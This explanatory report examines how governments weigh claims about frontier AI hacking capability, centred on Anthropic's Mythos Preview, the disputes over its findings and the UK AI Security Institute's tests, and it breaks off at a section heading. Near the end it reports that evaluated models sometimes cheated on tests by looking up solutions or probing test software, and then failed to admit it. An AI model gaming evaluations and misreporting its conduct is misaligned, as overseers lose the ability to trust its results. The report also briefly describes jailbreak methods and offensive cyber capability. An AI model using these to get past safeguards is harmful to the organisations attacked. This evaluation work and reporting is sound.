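# How Governments Judge Claims About the Cyber Capabilities of Frontier AI

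## What officials must judge when told that an AI model can hack

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies build them for programming, research and office work, and the skills that make them good at programming also make them good at breaking into computers. In spring 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI revealed models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in important software. Governments then had to decide whether to warn hospitals and banks, ask for a delay, restrict access, or leave the matter to the companies. The ministers and senior officials who make such decisions can rarely check the technical claim themselves. Few people can, and almost all of them work in the private sector, as the Washington think tank CSIS observes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

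### A flawed program

Suppose a water company runs a small program that receives customers' meter readings. Each message includes the customer's name. The programmer reserved 64 characters of memory for the name but forgot to make the program check its length. When a 200-character name arrives, the extra characters overwrite the neighbouring memory, which holds the location of the next instruction the computer will run.

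The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break the program's security. On its own it may only crash the program. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw. Here it would be a 200-character "name" whose extra characters replace that location with one the attacker chose, so the water company's computer runs the attacker's commands. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate skills, and a test may cover only one of them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that British and American government testers used on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. ExploitBench starts from a known vulnerability and measures whether a model can build the whole exploit, so a high score does not establish whether the model would have noticed the missing check unaided.

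Developers can add safeguards to stop a model from writing such exploits for strangers. They can train the model to refuse and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. For example, a user might pretend that the water company has hired him to test its defences, or ask for the exploit in harmless-looking pieces. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class, such as all help with attacks. CSIS notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, either have no such safeguards or have ones that users can easily remove.

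Uplift is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free scanning program finds the missing length check in a minute, a frontier model that also finds it gives an attacker very little uplift. The size of the uplift therefore depends on the baseline, and people use different ones. The trade publication FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, explains uplift as assistance beyond a person's existing knowledge. By that measure, a novice who has never heard of memory errors gains a lot from the frontier model, even if the free scanner is readily available. How to measure uplift is also still unsettled. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027.

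### Capability, harm and action

People who brief officials tend to treat three questions as one: what the model can do in a test, how much harm that makes likely given the defences in place and the tools attackers already have, and what government should do. Someone who says "This model can hack water companies, so it must not be released" is answering all three, usually with evidence only for the first.

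Capability is the easiest of these to test, but it is also easy to overstate, because a result holds only for the conditions of the test. Officials need to know whether the testers gave the model the program's source code, pointed it to the flaw, switched off the computer's other protections or allowed it a thousand attempts.

Harm depends on how many companies run the meter program, how fast they install repairs and who would want to attack them, none of which can be learned by testing the model. Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, said that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. He worried most about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers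 used to pass them over because they were not worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. The same model can also help the water company's engineers find the missing check before attackers do, but CSIS sees a significant risk that attackers will move faster than defenders while the new defensive tools are still spreading.

Meserole and CSIS reached different conclusions about much the same models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meserole saw a continuation of a trend visible for nearly two years, with no sudden jump. CSIS wrote that the models' capabilities appear to change offensive cyber operations fundamentally, since models now do work that only skilled people could do before. Both can be right, because test scores may climb steadily while the danger to a particular water company rises suddenly once attacking it becomes easy enough to be worthwhile. Steady progress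 on tests is therefore poor evidence that the danger to potential targets has hardly changed.

Suppose testers give an unreleased model the source code of the meter program and ask for an exploit, and it succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. Two officials accept that figure. One has been told that 300 small water companies run the program, that most install updates once a year, and that no freely available model can do more than crash it. He wants the developer to hold the model back until the companies have patched the program. The other has learned that a free model already succeeds seven times out of ten. She concludes that attackers have what they need and that holding back the new model would mostly deprive defenders, so she wants the water companies' engineers to have it this week.

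Better information might settle that disagreement, but not every disagreement about what to do. Both officials could agree that a three-month delay would cut the chance of a serious attack on a water company from 3% to 2%, and still disagree about whether to delay. Hospitals and banks would lose three months in which they could have used the model to find flaws in their own systems, and the developer would lose money. The officials must judge whether reducing the risk of a town losing its water by one percentage point is worth that inconvenience to many people. The test result has no bearing on that judgment, and an engineer who has run the test is no better placed to make it than anyone else.

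An official may conclude that delay is right but lack the legal power to order it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified test of cyber capability, but developers give the government early access voluntarily, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The government does have other powers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contrasts this voluntary approach with the same administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

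### The bodies involved

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies and tests frontier models so that the government understands their risks. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology according to its own website, but is listed under the Cabinet Office on the government's central website (*AI Security Institute*). The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises public bodies and companies on defending their networks.

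The American list is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of what their models can do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the relevant events happened under its old name.

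The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the most sensitive government networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and other essential services. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The Treasury, which has long worked with banks on their security, leads a clearinghouse, established under the order, that checks reported vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair.

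The three questions fall roughly to different groups. AISI and CAISI know most about capability, and the National Cyber Security Centre and CISA know most about the state of the defences. The NSA works on both. More senior officials, who see summaries of the technical work, usually decide on action.

### Choosing whom to believe

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another. He disagreed with John Hardwig, who had called such trust blind, and named five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. When a model is unreleased, an official can usually learn something about the developer's competence, interests and record, but she hears arguments mostly from one side. Independent agreement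 exists only if the developer has let outsiders test the model.

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can check too. Most of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is esoteric, but a layperson can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never offers one, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into a smooth delivery, since a witness can be coached to speak smoothly. For an unreleased model, there may be no debate to watch, because critics who have never used it have little basis for a rebuttal.

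His treatment of agreement is the most exact part of the paper. Take a claim H, for instance that the model can break into a well-defended network. Suppose the developer would assert H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Hearing the assertion multiplies the odds on H by 0.8/0.2, or four, which takes an official from even odds to 80%. If a second, fully independent expert of the same quality agrees, the odds go up by four again, to sixteen to one, about 94%. Now replace the second expert with a partner company that has read the developer's report and repeats its conclusion nine times out of ten, true or false. The combined factor is (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9), which is still four. The partner has added nothing. In Goldman's terms, a second expert Y who agrees with a first expert X adds support only if

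P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A second source can support a developer's claim without working in complete isolation from the developer, as long as it would sometimes have caught the developer's mistake. Endorsements from ten companies may therefore be weaker evidence than an endorsement from one government laboratory that has run its own tests on the model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses AISI's earlier name, gives related reasons for the British government's decision to found it. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and tests touching on national security require secrets that only governments hold.

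Appraisals of competence include degrees, professional posts and the opinions of what Goldman calls meta-experts. An official can ask the scientists in her own agencies whether a developer's security team is competent. But there are few specialists and most work in industry, so many of those who could give an opinion will be the team's former colleagues or its competitors.

Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. An AI developer's interests are harder to correct for than a drug company's, because the developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. A reputation for building the most powerful model attracts customers and investors, but a reputation for building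 a dangerous one attracts regulators. Officials therefore can't tell whether to mark a claim up or down just from knowing that Anthropic or OpenAI has a stake in it. Government testers also face pressures. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) described an informal request that CAISSI's officials report to a White House office, and critics' fear that the centre might tone down its findings in deference to the industry.

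Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can predict it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a claim about hacking that only experts can judge can become one that anyone can check within an afternoon. The water company's manager does not need to understand memory errors to see that someone else controls his server. An official can also look up whether software makers confirmed the flaws that a developer said its last model had found.

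Officials can also check how past forecasts turned out. Early in 2025, a group of researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. Meserole told Congress that the leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and that Mythos later scored 93%. The forecast was respectable and should raise an official's confidence in people who extrapolate test scores, but it doesn't show that they can forecast attacks. A record of judging harm is hard to build because no one can count the attacks that a delay prevented. Goldman would also want officials to consider Meserole's interests, since he runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

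Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices cannot reliably use Goldman's list to judge between experts. Levy accepts that the five kinds of evidence mark out good experts and that people use them, but he objects that using them well already takes expertise. Independence is one example. Scientists properly rely on one another, and how much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, so an outsider cannot easily tell a sound consensus from groupthink. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in somebody else's field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a layperson who adjudicates between experts is at least as unreliable. In his view, laypeople actually extend trust they already have, say from a university to its graduates, and people whose trust was misplaced to begin with do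 this just as conscientiously.

Much of this applies to officials. To decide whether a government laboratory's result is independent of the developer's, an official would have to know who wrote the test tasks, who set up the model, and whether those choices could have changed the outcome, all of which are technical matters. Levy's argument is weaker where the facts can be observed directly. He concedes that some track records are easy to read, and replies that disputes with such records tend not to last. That seems about right for hacking, and it limits how far his objection applies, because an argument over whether an exploit works ends when somebody runs it on a realistic copy of the target. But arguments over how much harm will follow can go on for years, and an official has little defence against Levy's objection in those cases.

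Levy proposes building institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and stock exchanges replaced personal reputation once buyers and sellers no longer knew each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead emphasises verifiable evidence and warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on institutional faith. But an official who cannot verify the evidence herself still has to trust whoever does.

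## How Anthropic briefed governments on Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic was privately warning senior American officials that its Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare*. The officials had to decide how far to trust the company about a model that few people outside it had used. Part of the same government was trying to cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That label had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies, as Reuters noted in *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

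### The leak and the announcement

The public learned about Mythos by accident, because Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about the model, in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of such models to outpace defenders, so it planned to give some organisations early access to strengthen their software. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing the model.

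About a week before the official announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies about how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed deregulating AI, but a White House briefing on Mythos had worried him, TheWrap reported in *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

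On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would instead give the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws before other companies released similar models, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

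Anthropic also disclosed that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A company official said Anthropic had briefed CISA and NIST, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Later, on 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

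### What Anthropic claimed, and what outsiders could check

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a blog post published the same day, gave the technical evidence. It reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning.

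The largest reported jump was in building exploits. The researchers had earlier asked Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The researchers ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so the result does not mean that Mythos had 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer. They also tested the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

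The post's best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches the receiving computer has not yet confirmed. Each confirmation gives the start and end of a range, but OpenBSD checked only that the end was plausible. An attacker could therefore send a start about two billion bytes from the real position, which made the arithmetic for comparing positions overflow. OpenBSD then treated the same number as both before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. The flaw let a stranger crash the machine remotely but not take control of it. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found this flaw and produced several dozen other findings.

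Outsiders could check this example because OpenBSD's developers had already repaired the flaw and anyone could read the repair. The same was true of flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in Linux. But more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched. The company withheld their details to protect users, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, for several of the secret flaws. If Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

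Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws rested on a small sample. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent them the most severe flaws first, so the 198 might not resemble the rest. The main independent check at the time was the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which confirmed an improvement over earlier models.

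### The bank meeting and what officials said

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited. Many were already in Washington for a trade group's meeting. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signalled concern for the whole financial system and showed that the matter was separate from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Bloomberg does not mention Anthropic briefing the Federal Reserve directly.

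None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that would let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bessent and Powell also acted before outside experts had time to respond to the technical post. Calling the meeting was still reasonable, because a warning takes little of the banks' time if the claim turns out to be exaggerated, and the precautions they would take also help against other attackers. Officials would have needed better evidence for a step that was expensive or hard to reverse. Canada's central bank met with the country's major banks three days later, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

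Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until "our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic did not mention this agreement in its announcement. It wrote that it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. If Hassett was right, the government had secured the delay and had some say over when it ended, whereas on Anthropic's account the company had chosen to wait and could release the model once it judged its safeguards good enough.

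By May, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, had called Mythos "a watershed moment" and predicted "revolutionary warfare", MeriTalk reported. Carlini and colleagues had already called the model a watershed moment, and Lyons offered no separate evidence, so his remark should add little confidence in Anthropic's claims. At the same event, Nick Polk, who oversees federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, said the government was still working out the implications. He pointed out that attackers have to get into a network before they can exploit flaws inside it, so strong identity checks are as important as ever.

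Some later statements went beyond Anthropic's claims. Katie Arrington, until recently the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference that such a tool could find every vulnerability on a platform in seconds, according to Defense One's *Advanced AI models bring government to ‘reflection point,’ CIA official says* (2026). Anthropic had needed a thousand runs to search OpenBSD and did not claim to have found every flaw. More plausibly, Arrington thought that agencies no longer had the 30 days that federal rules allow for repairing a flaw, or the 15 days for a critical one. At the same conference, Dan Richard, a technology official at the CIA, called the new models a "reflection point" but was optimistic that they would help his agency handle its data and respond to threats.

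### Who could use the model

Within the American government, access to Mythos Preview did not match responsibility for cyber defence. Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the NSA was using the model by mid-April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. CAISI was reportedly testing the model too. CISA had received a briefing but no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so it could pass on a warning but could not use the model to look for flaws in the systems it protects. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff.

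The Treasury and other civilian agencies were asking for access. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the government's use of the model with Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA got full access only in June, when the White House had still not set clear rules for how it should use the model. By July the agency was searching government code for flaws, but Reuters could not establish how much code it had covered or how serious its findings were.

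Britain had access to Mythos through AISI from the start, while the European Union spent the spring asking for it. The European Commission was in talks with Anthropic by 17 April, Fortune (2026) reported. Weeks later it still had no access, although OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission's AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP reported that an AI Office official told a meeting that "in our analysis" Mythos had significant capabilities. The same official confirmed that the office had never had access to the model, so its analysis must have relied on what others had published.

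Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, and Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The delay continued because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems. By September ENISA was testing the successor model, Mythos 5, though neither side would say which configuration the agency had, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that the EU should not need a private American company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. It wanted the AI Office to be able to test offensive capabilities itself.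 Britain already had a laboratory that could run such tests, which probably helps explain why it did not have to wait.

Access was also uneven among companies. The first Glasswing members were mostly large technology firms. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* noted that the programme appeared to leave out major makers of the equipment that controls power grids and water plants, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic partly corrected this on 2 June by adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

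### What the partners found

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them and judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. The partners reported these totals through Anthropic, and outsiders could not examine most of the flaws.

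The results for open-source software are more informative, because Anthropic reported how many findings reviewers confirmed. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The 62.4% figure is less impressive than the 89% agreement reported in April, but it still supports the central claim. If the same rate holds for the remaining flaws, the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source software alone.

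Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90-day repair period, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Finding flaws makes software safer only once someone fixes them and users install the updates, so the early count of discoveries was a poor measure of how much Glasswing had reduced the danger.

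The programme's most striking public result came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. TNW's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Critics noticed that Mozilla's official security notice for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities*. The two numbers may be compatible, because one entry can cover several bugs, but readers can't tell from the notice how many of the 271 were dangerous.

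### The dispute over exaggeration

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers worldwide. After waiting weeks for access to Mythos Preview, he accepted an offer from someone who already had access to scan curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better.

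Experts and earlier tools had already examined curl thoroughly, and Stenberg accepted that the first tools had the easier job. But in October he announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026)). Curl had published only 188 in its whole history up to May. Unless most of the 22 were introduced after the scan in May, the scan missed many flaws that were still there to find. One scan of one program is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws found elsewhere, but it counts against the idea that Mythos could find nearly everything.

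A second challenge came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller or cheaper models a function containing a flaw that Anthropic had featured, from the operating system FreeBSD. The function copied incoming data without properly checking its length. All eight models noticed this, but only one of eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

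After a reader objected, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Three reported a vulnerability in it every time, and only one correctly found none in all three trials. This considerably weakens the original result, because a model's report of a flaw isn't evidence of one if the model would report it either way.

Fort had also told the models where to look, whereas Mythos had found the flaws in whole programs. In AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, small models scanned an entire codebase without such help and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So for simple flaws, the sceptics had a good case that cheap models inside a well-designed system could do much of what Anthropic had shown.

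They had much less evidence about exploits. Fort's models described how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but he did not have them build one, and he acknowledged that Mythos seemed to stand apart in building exploits. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two new academic tests. On ExploitBench, which then covered 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built exploits that took full control of the engine's process for 21. No other model did this for any flaw with the standard setup, though one did it for two with its own special tools. On ExploitGym, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The testers had switched off some security protections for ExploitGym, and Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. But the makers of ExploitBench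 checked the results and the full record of each attempt, which makes this stronger evidence than the Firefox experiment in April.

Mythos was therefore exceptional at exploiting flaws, as Anthropic had said, but the sceptics were right that it was less exceptional at finding them than many officials had been led to think. Withholding the model did little to stop attackers from finding simple flaws, since they could use other tools, but it denied them the best available means of turning difficult flaws into working attacks. Anthropic expected other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

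Motives were harder to settle than test results. An administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic gained from the attention, but AISLE had a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion because it sells a system that does not depend on Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no such product to sell, wrote on the day of the announcement that restricting access sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026)). The official who complained of fear tactics agreed that the government should evaluate every model, which is the best protection against a developer who exaggerates.

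### Whether governments could have seen it coming

Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, argued that the American government can only react to new capabilities because it has no reliable way to understand them as they emerge. He thought the government was partly to blame, because a company can hardly give a clear picture of its plans to a government that has labelled it a security risk.

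An official who followed the evidence before April would have expected a model like Mythos before long. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a model as "high capability" in cybersecurity for the first time, and Opus 4.6 found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. AISI had been measuring such abilities since 2023, and IAPS cites a British government estimate that they were doubling every four months. CAISI had testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

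She could not have predicted from the evidence when models would get better at building exploits, or how suddenly. In March, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Once Mythos existed, Anthropic could measure the change, but everyone else had to wait until the company shared the results or the model. Bailey was right on this narrower point, and only testing before release would have helped.

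But better foresight would not have solved every problem. Officials had at least a week or two of warning before the announcement, and CISA still waited until June for a model the NSA was using in April. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that meetings with companies are usually a waste of time unless agencies have people who can turn what they learn into policy and talk to the operators of the systems at risk. CISA employed many of those people, and the administration had spent the previous year cutting the agency.

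## How the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the British government already had information beyond the company's own account. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that AISI had worked with Anthropic on the model before its deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Only a handful of organisations had such early access, according to a minister in the House of Lords (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI published its results about a week after the announcement.

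AISI gave Mythos Preview tests that it had also given to earlier models, on simulated systems with known weaknesses. Anthropic had therefore not chosen the tests, and AISI could compare the results with those of other models. The tests did not cover the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software.

### Puzzles at four levels

In AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a simulated system to read a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, called the flag. The flag is either right or wrong, so nobody needs to judge the quality of the answer. A task may require working out what a program does from its compiled form, or exploiting a memory error like the missing length check in the water company's program. AISI built the harder tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos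 in cyber attack tests*.

AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The task counts below are for the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time, which its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported the scores, which Mythos Preview achieved in April.

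| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | About 95% |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 | About 85% |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | About 93% |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 73% |

Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks, probably because AISI let it work much longer on them. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at the two lower difficulty levels and 50 million at the two higher ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written before the Mythos results, found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Officials comparing two success rates should therefore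 first ask how many tokens each model could use.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, so Mythos Preview's 73% a year later was a large change. At the end of April 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

### A simulated company network

Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI built cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out dozens of steps in the right order, as a real attack requires. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to explore the network, find vulnerable machines, steal login details, move from one section to the next and reach a protected database. The route has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about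 20 hours to complete them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole route, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress then, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power plant or factory. Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn took the failure as a sign that the model lacked some of the skills needed in complex networks. But in May, AISI reported in *How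 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A failed test can therefore become outdated within weeks, even if the developer announces no new model.

AISI said its ranges were easier than real targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A model could scan every machine and guess passwords freely, which on a monitored network could alert the security team and end the attack early. The Last Ones also contains a deliberate route to the database, which a real network may not have. NIST noted this route when AISI and CAISI later used the range together. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it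 had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI also had to check that models had solved the tasks without cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the software that ran the test. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, so staff read the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability score. As far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any published result. That assurance depends on staff recognising cheating, which will get harder as models improve.

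### What ten attempts can establish

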